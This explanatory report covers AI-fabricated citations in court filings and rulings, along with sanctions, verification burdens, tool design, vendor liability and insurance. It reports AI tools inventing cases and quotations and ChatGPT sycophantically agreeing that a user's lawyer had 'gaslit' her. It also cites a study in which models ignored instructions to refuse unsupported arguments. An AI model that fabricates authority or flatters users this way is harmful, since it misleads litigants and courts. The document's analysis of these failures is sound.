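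The court listed sanctions ranging from a public admonition to costs orders, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. Contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or meant to interfere with justice. The judges thought the evidence against the barrister met the threshold for starting proceedings, because she had either included the false cases deliberately or been untruthful about using AI. They decided against it, partly because she was so junior and partly because questions remained about how others had supervised her. They referred both lawyers to their regulators. In *Ayinde*, as in the American decisions, the court treated the lawyer's explanation as seriously as the false citation.

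The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of British cases, which grew from the two or three he knew of in February 2025 to 100 in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classes 64 as involving people without lawyers, 18 as involving lawyers or law firms, and the rest as mixed or unclear. His list is broader than Charlotin's because it includes suspected and disputed cases. Only one entry comes from the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which can strike a solicitor off.

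In June 2026, a Canadian lawyer who had used fabricated citations had to pay the Law Society of Ontario C$31,150 in costs, which cover the regulator's expenses and are not a fine. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) calls it the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. In 2025, the regulator in Victoria, Australia, restricted a solicitor who had given a family court a list of nonexistent cases. He may no longer run his own practice or handle clients' money, and must work under supervision for two years. He had apologised to the court and paid the other side's costs. Restrictions like these address the underlying problem, a lawyer working without anyone to check him, more directly than a fine does.

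### Whether sanctions deter

Rule 11 sanctions are meant to deter, but recorded cases have risen every year despite the publicity around *Mata* and hundreds of later orders. Vaquill AI counted 4 American cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Manasco concluded that fines do not work. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Law that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention.

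Yet the number of recorded cases depends on how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, how often they leave a false citation in, and how often someone notices and records it. Sanctions probably affect mainly how often lawyers leave false citations in. If cases continue at the pace recorded up to 10 October, the American total for lawyers in 2026 will be about 465, or 2.2 times the total for 2025. In a Law360 Pulse survey that Hicks cites, the share of summer associates (law students working at firms) who use AI at work rose from 80% to 96% in a year. If use in filings also grew by a fifth and lawyers checked as carefully as before, the chance of a false citation being noticed and recorded would need to have risen by about 87% to explain the whole increase. That is possible, since opponents now look for false citations and can win their fees by finding them.

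The quarterly figures that Robert reports point the other way.

| Period in 2026 | Cases worldwide | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 462 | 5.1 |
| April–June | 435 | 4.8 |
| July–September | 376 | 4.1 |
| 1 October–23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

Some of this fall is probably an artefact of how cases are recorded. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the total leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin added roughly a third more of the older cases after that. The third-quarter count will certainly rise too, and if it grows by a third, it will reach about 500 and exceed the first-quarter count, which has had longer to fill up. Charlotin also told Bloomberg Law in late 2025 that keeping the record was starting to feel like too much, so some recent cases may have been missed.

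Even if the fall is real, it is weak evidence for deterrence. Charlotin attributes it mostly to better models and tools, which reduce false citations whether or not anyone fears a sanction.

By a rough calculation, ordinary fines would have a weak effect. At 10 minutes per citation and $300 an hour, fully checking a brief with 20 citations costs about $1,000 of a lawyer's time. With the median payment of $3,000, skipping the check would lose money on average only if the chance of a penalty were above one in three. With a payment of $15,000, the chance would still need to be above one in fifteen. Nobody knows the actual chance, but the gaps in the database suggest that it is much lower. Research on crime has also generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the size of the punishment. Looking up every citation in every brief when it is filed would therefore probably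 do more than tripling the fines.

The calculation leaves out the larger losses. A lawyer who files false citations may be removed from the case, as in Alabama, or sued by the client, and the order will appear whenever someone searches for their name. Clients will also notice a judge's letter. These losses are much harder to ignore than $3,000, and a firm with a reputation to protect has more to lose than a solo lawyer with few clients.

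Sanctions also do not deter people who do not think they are taking a risk. Schwartz believed that ChatGPT was a kind of search engine, Jacquelene Robinson believed that her platform had checked her citations, and the lawyers in *Lacey* believed that a colleague had checked theirs. A heavier fine would not have changed those beliefs, though hearing about one might have. Elrod wrote that ignorance of the risk is no longer an excuse, which is a fair rule for lawyers, but they can still be unaware of the risk.

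Awards of the opponent's fees are easier to defend because their justification does not depend on deterrence. The opponent's lawyers had to spend hours looking for cases that did not exist, and the $59,500 order in Illinois made the firm responsible pay for that time.

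## Checks by judges, opposing lawyers and people without a lawyer

A court can award fees for a false citation only after someone finds it. If the filer has not checked, the person who finds it is usually an opposing lawyer, the judge, or one of the judge's law clerks, who help with research and drafting. They did some of this checking before AI. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* reports that Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, often received briefs citing cases that did not support their arguments, and that opposing lawyers or her clerks sometimes pointed this out.

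### The cost of looking for an invented case

A search for a real case ends when the case appears, but a careful reader looking for an invented case tries other courts, years and spellings, as Wilner did for *Booth v. Allstate*, before concluding that it does not exist. The opponent must still answer the legal point, which may be right even though the case is fake.

Judges complain mostly about the time that fake citations take up. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Laredo, Texas, sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the other side had supplied. According to Bloomberg Law, she wrote that her court, one of the busiest in the country, had "scant resources to spare" for finding such errors. Lee Dunst, a New York magistrate judge, found five nonexistent cases in one motion and had to survey the law on AI misconduct instead of settling a routine question of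 procedure.

Nobody seems to have published figures for the hours that clerks and judges spend on these checks. For opposing lawyers, the closest measure of time spent is the fees that courts award them. At $500 an hour, the $59,500 award in Illinois would pay for 119 hours, but such awards can include the cost of arguing about the sanction, so the checking itself probably took much less time.

Many opponents never recover what they spend on finding false citations, because each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers unless the judge orders otherwise. Even an order may not bring prompt payment. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the lawyer in *Flycatcher* gave the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations the "runaround" when they tried to collect, so the judge ordered him to pay.

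An opponent who misses the false citations may also lose the chance of an award, as happened in *Noland*. That result is fair if the award is meant as compensation, since the lawyers had spent no time exposing the fake quotations. Courts do not seem to have sanctioned anyone merely for missing an opponent's false citation, but a lawyer who answers a brief without opening its main cases serves the client badly.

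The opponent's check disappears if both sides rely on AI. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, the judge removed all four lawyers in June 2026. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that both sides had used it. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court* advises lawyers who find a false citation to first raise it civilly with the other side. This gives an honest opponent the chance to correct the filing before the judge spends time on it.

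Judges do not always check a filing, even when they suspect a problem. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka* (January 2026), a federal court in Kansas warned a self-represented plaintiff about AI without establishing whether his brief contained any invented material. Charlotin ran the brief through his own checking software, which found at least two hallucinations.

### Errors in the courts' own orders

A false citation that nobody catches can end up in a ruling, as nearly happened in *Lacey*. In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings containing errors that came from their own offices. Senate Judiciary Committee chair Chuck Grassley asked both judges for an explanation that October. The table draws on their letters, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025), and on the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases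 Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

| | Julien Neals, New Jersey | Henry Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool and purpose | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, to help draft the order |
| Explanation | The intern broke the judge's rules and the law school's, and told nobody | An early draft went onto the public record before anyone had reviewed it |
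| New safeguards | A written ban on AI in drafting, and several levels of review | A second independent review, with every cited case printed and attached |

Wingate's safeguard, which requires printing every case, seems the better of the two. Neals's chambers already had a ban, and the intern ignored it. Someone who has to print every case will usually notice if one does not exist, at least if the copies come from a legal database.

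Wingate's order temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties and quoted four phrases that are not in the law. It also relied on declarations from four people who, the appeals court later wrote, "may not even exist".

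The state's lawyers pointed out the errors within two days. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version with the original date, took the first one off the public record and called the mistakes "clerical". He refused to say more until Grassley asked. The corrected version still cited a nonexistent Fourth Circuit decision, which a local news outlet had questioned that same month.

On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had since issued and sent the case to another judge. Its reasons included the fabrications and his misreading of Supreme Court precedent. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, notes that the state can enforce the law while the case continues. The teachers, students and parents who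 had sued lost their protection partly because of errors made in the judge's office.

A lawyer who had behaved this way would probably have faced a fine or a referral to the bar. Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* suggests that judges are unlikely to face similar penalties. The threat of fines for bad rulings could influence how judges decide, which is a good reason not to impose them. But a prompt public explanation would not threaten their independence, and here it took three months and a senator's letter to get one.

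False citations can also reach an order through a lawyer, because American trial judges often sign orders that the winning side has drafted. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce ruling that relied on nonexistent cases. The court suspected that the husband's lawyer had written the ruling. The losing side should therefore look up the cases in a ruling before deciding whether to appeal. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that this costs less than the appeal.

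### Courts' rules for themselves

The federal courts issued their first guidance on AI for judges and their staff on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order. According to a summary in a letter to Grassley from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the guidance only makes recommendations. It advises judges not to delegate decisions to AI, and advises anyone using AI to verify everything it produces, take extreme care with novel legal questions and consider whether to disclose their use. Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reported that the courts declined to release the text.

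Rule 10.430 in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) required every state court that did not ban generative AI to adopt a policy on its use by 15 December 2025. Each policy must require users to take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct errors, and must forbid them to enter confidential information into public systems. The law firm Walsworth (2025) reported in December that no court in the state had banned generative AI completely.

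The rule covers everything court staff do with AI, but it covers judges only outside their work of deciding cases. For that work, a separate standard lists what judges "should" do, including verifying material that others prepare for them. A California law clerk who drafted an order with AI would therefore have to verify it, while the judge who signed it would only be advised to, though the general code of judicial ethics would still apply. This seems backwards, because the judge's signature gives the order its force. The disclosure requirement is also narrow. It applies only to public material that consists entirely of AI output, so a clerk could avoid it by writing one paragraph of the material.

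Canada's Federal Court has promised not to use AI to make its decisions without first consulting the public. Neither of these texts contains that promise.

### Screening filings with software

No court seems to have announced that it screens every filing with software, but companies sell products for this purpose. eCourtDate's *AI Detection* describes one that flags text AI may have written. The company says a person reviews each flag because detection can be wrong, especially about the writing of people whose first language is not English.

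AI-text detectors carry a large risk of flagging the wrong filings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports on a study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in four state courts. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County. The researchers then calibrated their method on filings that Charlotin had recorded as containing hallucinations and on filings from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Even a perfect detector would therefore flag many filings there, without showing whether the cases they cite are real.

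Looking up the citations is more useful, but automatically rejecting filings with unmatched citations would be unfair because free databases are incomplete. If 10% of genuine citations were missing from CourtListener, as in the older appellate briefs, and the gaps were random, a brief with 20 genuine citations would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of containing at least one that the software could not find. A rejection on the last day for filing could make someone lose the case. A court could instead show filers the unmatched citations and let them file anyway.

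National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* proposes that, instead of relying on the database, courts require lawyers to attach a copy of every case they cite. The filing system would reject any brief with a copy missing. Most lawyers would then notice if a case did not exist. But in *Mata* the lawyers filed copies that ChatGPT had invented, and software that only matched names would have accepted them. The proposal also covers only lawyers, who are a minority of the people filing false citations.

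### What binds people without a lawyer

Rule 11 and many court orders on AI apply to self-represented litigants who sign their own filings. The bar's conduct rules do not apply to them, so no regulator can discipline them. They can also be fined for bad legal arguments, while Rule 11 bars such fines against a lawyer's client.

Judges mostly warn people without a lawyer who file fabricated material. Charlotin's database included 25 such American cases dated between 9 and 23 January 2026. In 16, the only outcome was a warning. One litigant had to pay $500, another had to pay the other side's costs, and a magistrate judge in Texas recommended permanently dismissing a third person's case. A Texas appeals court found that nearly all the cases cited in one brief seemed fictitious, but still considered the appeal on its merits. Only 4 of the 18 lawyers in the same two weeks got just a warning. These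 numbers are small, and some outcomes were still open.

### Why they can check least

People without a lawyer can use the same free chatbots as everyone else but have fewer ways to check the output. According to Liu and colleagues, commercial databases routinely charge up to $100 for a search, and the federal courts' records system charges by the page. CourtListener is free but incomplete, and it has no citator yet. Many public law libraries offer free access to a commercial database, but only to people who can get there during opening hours.

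Hicks describes a Free Law Project connector that lets several popular AI assistants look up real cases in CourtListener instead of guessing. But people won't install it unless they know that AI can invent cases, and courts have found that many self-represented litigants don't know this.

In Canada, the Federation of Law Societies maintains CanLII, which gives everyone free access to judgments from all the country's courts. Its coverage is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. In a 2025 decision, Ontario's human rights tribunal wrote that checking whether a cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". In the United States, checking is similarly simple for a well-known Supreme Court case, but not for an unpublished trial court ruling that has only a Westlaw number.

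Free access to judgments lets people check citations, but they may not do so. Britain also has free databases of judgments, yet most cases on Matthew Lee's British list involve people without lawyers. Free access makes it easier to spot invented cases than misrepresented ones, because understanding what a judgment decided takes some legal training.

### Whether to punish them like lawyers

Liu and colleagues warn that if courts raise penalties and do nothing else, people without lawyers may stop using AI while law firms that can afford the databases keep using it. That would hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer, because some help with a deadline or a form is better than none. Charlotin, who has read more of these cases than almost anyone, told Bloomberg Law that AI has still improved access to justice.

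The opposing lawyer spends the same hours checking an invented case, whoever filed it. The lawyer's client may be a small landlord or a former spouse who is also short of money, and may never recover the cost. AI also lets people file more. In *Mitchel v. Stellantis Financial Services* (2025), a federal court in Virginia observed that AI helps self-represented litigants write "voluminous pleadings" as well as false ones.

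The equal burden is a good argument for making a litigant compensate the opponent for lost time, at least after a warning. It is a weaker argument for a fine, which compensates nobody and depends more on how much the person was to blame. Blame should depend on what the person could have checked. Anyone with an internet connection can search for a published case by name, so citing an invented one again after a warning deserves a penalty. Missing that a later court overruled a real case is more forgivable, because checking this reliably usually requires a paid citator.

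Warnings about AI would be more useful before a litigant's first filing than after it. Liu and colleagues recommend that the guides courts already give to self-represented litigants explain the risks of AI and how to verify a citation. If litigants had this guidance, a judge could more fairly treat a first false citation as carelessness rather than ignorance.

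## Tool and office designs that keep a lawyer answerable

Accountability for a citation requires a named person who can check it, has a reason to, and can later show what they checked. In *Lacey*, nobody had the job of checking. Jacquelene Robinson had that job but saw no reason to do it, because she believed Irys had already checked. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer could not convincingly explain to the court where her quotations came from.

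A written policy does not by itself ensure that lawyers check AI output. One of the firms in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the Mississippi case in which both sides had used AI, required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed hallucinations. Williams (2026) points out in *From Process to Evidence* that the policy gave no guidance on how much checking the tool and task needed. He argues that courts and bar associations fall back on policies, training and checklists because they have no measurements of how often each tool fails.

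No published study appears to have tested the following features with practising lawyers on finished briefs, so the evidence for them comes from related tasks or doesn't exist.

| Feature | Failure it addresses | Evidence that it reduces errors |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the exact passage | Misrepresented authority, wrong pincite | One controlled study with law students, which tested links as part of a larger tool |
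| Citator status beside each case | Overruled case cited as current law | None, only recommended |
| Statement of which databases the tool searched | False belief that a tool searched or checked more than it did | None, only recommended |
| Refusal when no authority fits | Near match cited in place of a missing authority | Fewer wrong citations on a benchmark |
| Log of queries and sources | Nobody can reconstruct what happened | None, only recommended |
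| Block on filing until a lawyer has opened and marked each citation | Skipped checks and late additions | Forced pauses reduce over-reliance in other fields, with exceptions |
| Second reader who did not draft the text | Drafter's blind spots | None for citations |

### Links, citator flags and search coverage

When a defendant in a debt case never responds, a Los Angeles court must still check the creditor's papers before ruling for the creditor. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi, et al., 2026) describes an assistant for this review. A model picks out passages from the case file that bear on a legal requirement. Software then searches the original documents for each passage and discards any it cannot find, and the model writes its recommendation from the rest. The reviewer sees the recommendation beside the quoted passages and can open the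 page each one came from.

Sixty-six law students reviewed real cases, some with the assistant and some without it. They averaged about 94% accuracy with the assistant and 88% without it, and took about 37 seconds per requirement with it and 49 without. Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted a few that students working alone avoided.

Because the study compared the assistant with no assistant, it cannot show how much the links contributed. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that comes closer to measuring this. Among 206 law students, AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time for a task by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. But checking seven known requirements in a file of about 55 pages is easier than legal research, where the reader may not have the right case.

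Links can also make people less careful. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions, and about two-thirds of them got answers with links. People trusted the answers with links more, even when the links came at random from other people's questions. They checked the links in only 193 of 1,976 answers, even though hovering over a link counted as a check. These people had nothing at stake, and a lawyer preparing a brief should check more often. Legal professionals interviewed for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) wanted output that they could trace to its source text, but their preference isn't evidence that tracing reduces errors.

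Showing the citator status beside each case would warn a lawyer when a real, relevant decision is no longer good law. But the symbol alone can mislead, because a red flag may concern a point unrelated to the brief, and a case with a positive symbol can repeat overruled law, as *Reynolds* did with *Casey*. A better display would include the sentence from the later decision that caused the flag, so the lawyer can judge whether the flag matters. Hiding flagged cases, as Westlaw's tool may have done in the Stanford audit, is worse than showing them.

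A statement of coverage might read: "Searched CourtListener on 3 March. Did not search Westlaw or statutes. No citator check." Robinson would have learned from this that her draft still needed checking. People may stop reading a notice that never changes, so it should appear beside the answer and describe that particular search. Official approval of a product can cause a similar misunderstanding. According to Williams, the New York courts' approval of an AI tool means that it is technologically safe, not that it suits legal research.

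### Refusals, logs and enforced checks

A tool that refuses when it finds no suitable authority leaves the lawyer with a gap, which is easier to notice than a wrong case. In Demir's test, accepting an answer only when two models agreed roughly halved the wrong citations. Asking a model to refuse is less reliable. Demir cites a study that told models to stop if an argument had no factual basis, and most of them wrote the argument anyway. He also trained a small open model to imitate a decision model's probabilities. The small model runs on a single graphics card, so a firm could screen citations without sending a client's draft to an outside company.

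If a tool refuses too often, a frustrated lawyer may turn to a chatbot that answers everything. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore want tools to choose among several responses, such as giving a narrower answer, asking for a missing fact or correcting a false premise. If a lawyer asks about an appeal deadline, for example, a good tool would first ask whether the federal government is a party. Under their proposed scoring, a tool that states an unsupported deadline as settled law gets no credit for its choice of response.

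Logs prevent few errors, but they help people find out how an error happened. A useful log records each query, the model version, the documents the software fetched and the passages a person opened. Williams reports that Gerald Lebovits, a New York judge, regards draft histories, metadata and prompt logs as the only kind of evidence about AI use that courts can now get. In *Fletcher*, such a log could have shown which of the six sources the lawyer named had produced the false quotations.

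A log from one product will often be incomplete. The lawyers interviewed for *Lexplorer* (2026) often searched with Google and kept their notes in a separate text editor. Logs are also risky for the people who keep them, since they can reveal a lawyer's strategy or show that nobody opened a case. Williams cites a New York ruling, *Assini v. Hayward* (2026), that gives a litigant's prompts conditional protection as trial preparation material. A firm that fears disclosure may prefer to keep no log, unless courts count a good record in its favour.

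A filing block compares the final draft with a list of citations that a named lawyer has opened and marked. The software holds the brief until the list covers every citation in the draft, and it cancels a mark if anyone later changes the citation or the sentence it supports. This would have stopped the late quotations in *Del Biaggio* and the unread final version in *Noland*, if the lawyers had marked honestly.

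Designers call such steps cognitive forcing functions, interruptions that make a person think before accepting a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on bad AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. Users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites evidence that forced steps can worsen automation bias, and that physicians develop alert fatigue. Lawyers who have to tick dozens of boxes late at night will probably do so without reading them.

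A better block would ask the lawyer to select the supporting sentence in the opinion before showing the software's verdict. Selecting a sentence takes longer than ticking a box but is hard to do without opening the case. The block also needs an emergency override that records who used it and why, because a missed deadline can do a client more harm than an unchecked citation.

A second reader who did not write the brief has no memory of what a passage was supposed to mean. When Worledge and colleagues prepared the correct answers for their study, their trained law students agreed with each other on only 88% to 97% of decisions about the five requirements that cases sometimes failed, so the researchers took the majority view of three. If two readers each missed 20% of errors independently, both would miss only 4%. In practice they would miss more, because they would struggle with the same difficult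 passages and each might rely on the other. To limit that reliance, the second reader should not see the first reader's marks. Two solo lawyers could check each other's briefs if their clients agreed.

### One brief with ten citations

Suppose a lawyer in Ohio is opposing a motion to dismiss a client's federal disability claim in a brief with ten citations. Hicks matches each kind of mistake to whatever can catch it, and the table does the same for individual citations. Software checks whether all ten cited sources exist and whether the names and quotations match, and the table's last column shows who does most of the remaining work.

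| Citation | What the software leaves open | Main checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1. *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, quoted for the test on a motion to dismiss | Whether the quotation is in context | Software |
| 2. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, quoted for the same test | Whether the quotation is in context | Software |
| 3. A section of the Americans with Disabilities Act | Everything, if the tool covers only cases | Junior lawyer |
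| 4. A federal regulation | Everything, as with the statute | Junior lawyer |
| 5. A trial court ruling with only a Westlaw number | Whether "not found" means invented or missing | Junior lawyer |
| 6. A Fourth Circuit decision | Whether the brief presents it as persuasive only | Junior lawyer |
| 7. An "id." citation with a quotation | Which source it refers to, and whether the words are there | Junior lawyer |
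| 8. The Sixth Circuit decision that the main argument rests on | Whether it supports the argument | Signer |
| 9. A Sixth Circuit decision paraphrased for an exception | Whether the exception covers these facts | Signer |
| 10. A Sixth Circuit decision against the client | Whether the brief distinguishes it fairly | Signer |

A lawyer makes the final decision on every citation. For the first two, the junior lawyer reads the highlighted sentence and marks it, which takes about a minute each. If the junior lawyer then spends ten minutes on each of the next five and the signer spends twenty on each of the last three, the junior lawyer works for 52 minutes and the signer for an hour. Spending ten minutes on every citation would take slightly less time in total, but the three cases that could decide the motion would get no more attention than a familiar quotation from *Iqbal*.

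A program that compares statements with their sources can suggest which statements to check first. *GANDR* (2026) describes one that checks legal answers claim by claim. Two annotators with legal training questioned about 80% of the claims it flagged, but it did not flag about one in eight of the claims they questioned. It would probably miss a larger share in everyday use, because flagged claims made up three-quarters of the test sample.

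Checking a brief's citations will not reveal a case it should have cited but omitted, so someone who has not read the draft should search separately for binding decisions against the client, using a citator and a commercial database.

If the judge asks about citation 5 a month later, the firm could produce a record like this one.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Software result | Not found on CourtListener, 3 March, 10:12 |
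| Opened by | Junior lawyer, by name, on Westlaw, 10:20 |
| Statement in the brief | Copied from the draft |
| Supporting passage | Page 4, second paragraph, copied from the ruling |
| Citator | No negative treatment on 3 March |
| Later changes | None before filing |
| Signer | Reviewed this entry on 4 March |

The copied passage is the most useful entry in the record, because the time a case was opened does not show that anyone read it. The record would not excuse a false citation, but it would help the judge tell whether the lawyer misread the case or never checked it. Because the record contains no prompts, the firm could hand it over without revealing how it developed its arguments.

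### What vendors promise and disclaim

Software companies usually make the user responsible for accuracy. *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, from the English law firm Browne Jacobson, notes that most AI suppliers significantly limit their liability. OpenAI's usage policy forbids people to use its services for "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is involved. Clio's *OpenAI’s Usage Policies Update and the Case for Legal-Specific AI* shows that an earlier version had a similar condition, though many readers took the new wording to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering legal questions. After the change, Artificial Lawyer asked GPT-5 how to hire an employee and got a detailed account of the relevant English law (*OpenAI ‘Stops Giving Legal Advice’, But Has It Really?*, 2025).

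Such terms still matter in court. According to an expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, a malpractice claim needs some kind of agreement to give legal advice, which the terms disclaim. Another expert suggests that OpenAI could countersue a user for breaking the terms. Warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes have already helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge cited them among her reasons for ruling against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement in a lawsuit.

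A company has less protection for what it advertises. DoNotPay promoted its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", and in 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused it of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The same requirement for evidence could apply to a research vendor that promises citations free of hallucinations, though the vendor might argue that the promise is true when read narrowly.

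The leading lawsuit over an AI company's legal output is *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, which the insurer filed in Chicago in March 2026. Kalish (2026) sets out the allegations in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim, and her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. She gave ChatGPT their correspondence and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT agreed that he had. She then fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings across two lawsuits, including a filing with a fabricated citation. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

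Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and assisting an abuse of the courts. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May. It argues that the complaint should be against the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), and that ChatGPT only predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that the claims require. Nippon replies that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI is responsible under product liability law for the tool it designed. The case was still pending in October.

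Nippon's reply seems stronger on intent, since a court can examine what the company knew and intended. But OpenAI has a good point about the users, because Dela Torre chose to file the papers after her lawyer had told her she could not. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the real failure was designing ChatGPT with no point at which it would refuse, and that accuracy and disclaimers are irrelevant. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) treats false output as a foreseeable engineering risk. If so, neither developers nor lawyers can claim to be surprised by it.

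Even a win for Nippon would not settle who pays when a lawyer files a false citation from a research tool. Nippon, an insurer, was the opponent of a person without a lawyer, and a lawyer who checks nothing makes a less sympathetic plaintiff. No lawyer appears to have recovered money from a research vendor over a false citation. The question will come up more often as general AI companies sell to lawyers directly. Copilot for Legal, which has more than 20 legal skills, made Microsoft the fourth large AI company in five months to build a legal product (Ambrogi, 2026, *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*). A company that markets its product's legal skills will find it harder to argue that the product only predicts words.

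Buyers could also ask vendors to permit outside testing, which some large vendors have avoided. Williams points out that courts have for over a decade accepted software that finds relevant documents in large collections of evidence, because experts can measure its error rate on samples. Research tools are harder to measure because every answer is different and one invented case in a brief matters more than a small average error rate. Outside testers also see only a tool's output, so they can miss failures visible only inside the system. Williams wants shared benchmarks and a test kit that firms can run on their own files. He argues that without them, testing falls to legal aid offices and individual lawyers, who are least equipped to do it.

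### What malpractice insurers ask

Insurers can influence a firm before anything goes wrong, because it must renew its cover. Their questions at renewal have become more urgent as AI claims arrive. Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, reports that 7 of 13 insurers of American lawyers saw more AI-related claims over the past year. In earlier surveys, underwriters had worried about AI but had not seen claims. A majority of the 13 also planned to raise their rates in 2026, according to Insurance Business' *AI claims reach legal malpractice market*, though wire fraud and rising defence costs are also increasing their expenses.

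Browne Jacobson suggests that insurers ask law firms how they monitor AI errors, whether clients have consented to the use of AI, and whether a person reviews all AI output before it goes to a court or client. But Sean Burke, a broker quoted in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, calls renewal questions largely a "check-the-box inquiry" for now. He expects firms without documented procedures to lose access to the best insurance terms within 12 to 18 months, and advises keeping an audit trail of AI-generated content.

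In England, a law firm owner told the Law Gazette that the insurance renewal form had a surprising number of questions about AI. In a poll at one session of a Law Society risk conference, almost half the respondents thought individual fee-earners were responsible for managing AI use, and only 24% chose the supervising or managing partner. A broker said this would be "frightening" for insurers. One consultant expects insurers to worry more about firms that claim to have banned AI, because their staff are probably using it without any controls.

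Most American malpractice policies have no express exclusion for AI, according to Burke. But he thinks an insurer might refuse to cover a brief with six fictitious cases that nobody had verified, on the ground that filing it was not a legal service. This argument seems weak, because failing to check research is typical of the negligence that malpractice insurance covers. Contracts with vendors can create a less obvious gap. Browne Jacobson warns that professional policies commonly exclude losses where the insured firm has signed away its right to recover from someone else. A firm that accepts a vendor's liability cap without consulting its insurer might therefore have no claim against either.

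### Who should share the responsibility

| Who answers | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signer only | The signer reads the cases | Firms and vendors choose and build the tools but bear little of the cost |
| Signer and firm | The firm pays for databases, checking time and second readers | A firm may treat a written policy as enough, and a solo lawyer gains nothing |
| Signer and vendor | The vendor tests its tool, discloses its limits and makes it refuse more often | Lawyers may check less, and vendors may raise prices or refuse ordinary questions |

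Holding only the signer answerable is simple and makes clear whom a judge should question. This works well for a solo lawyer, who controls the whole process. In a larger firm, a partner other than the signer may set the deadline, choose the software and decide that no one has time for a second reading. If only the signer is answerable, the firm can save money by setting tight deadlines, buying worse software and skipping second readings.

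When a firm shares responsibility with the lawyer who signs a brief, the people who control the budget bear some of the consequences. It is hard to decide when a firm has done enough. Courts and insurers should ask for the checking records of the brief in question and a few others from the same month, rather than accept a written policy. These records would show whether the firm follows its policy in ordinary work.

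Vendors know more than their customers about how their tools fail and can fix a fault once for everyone, which is a reason to hold them liable. But full liability for any wrong answer would make lawyers less careful, and it would be hard to prove whether the tool, the lawyer or the facts lost a case. Liability for specific promises would be more workable. A vendor could guarantee that every linked case exists, that every quotation appears in the opinion, that the citator status is current and that the tool searched the databases it lists. Vendors can check these things cheaply with ordinary software, and a judge can easily tell whether they were true. The lawyer would remain responsible for whether the case supports the argument, because that depends on facts about the client that the vendor may never see.
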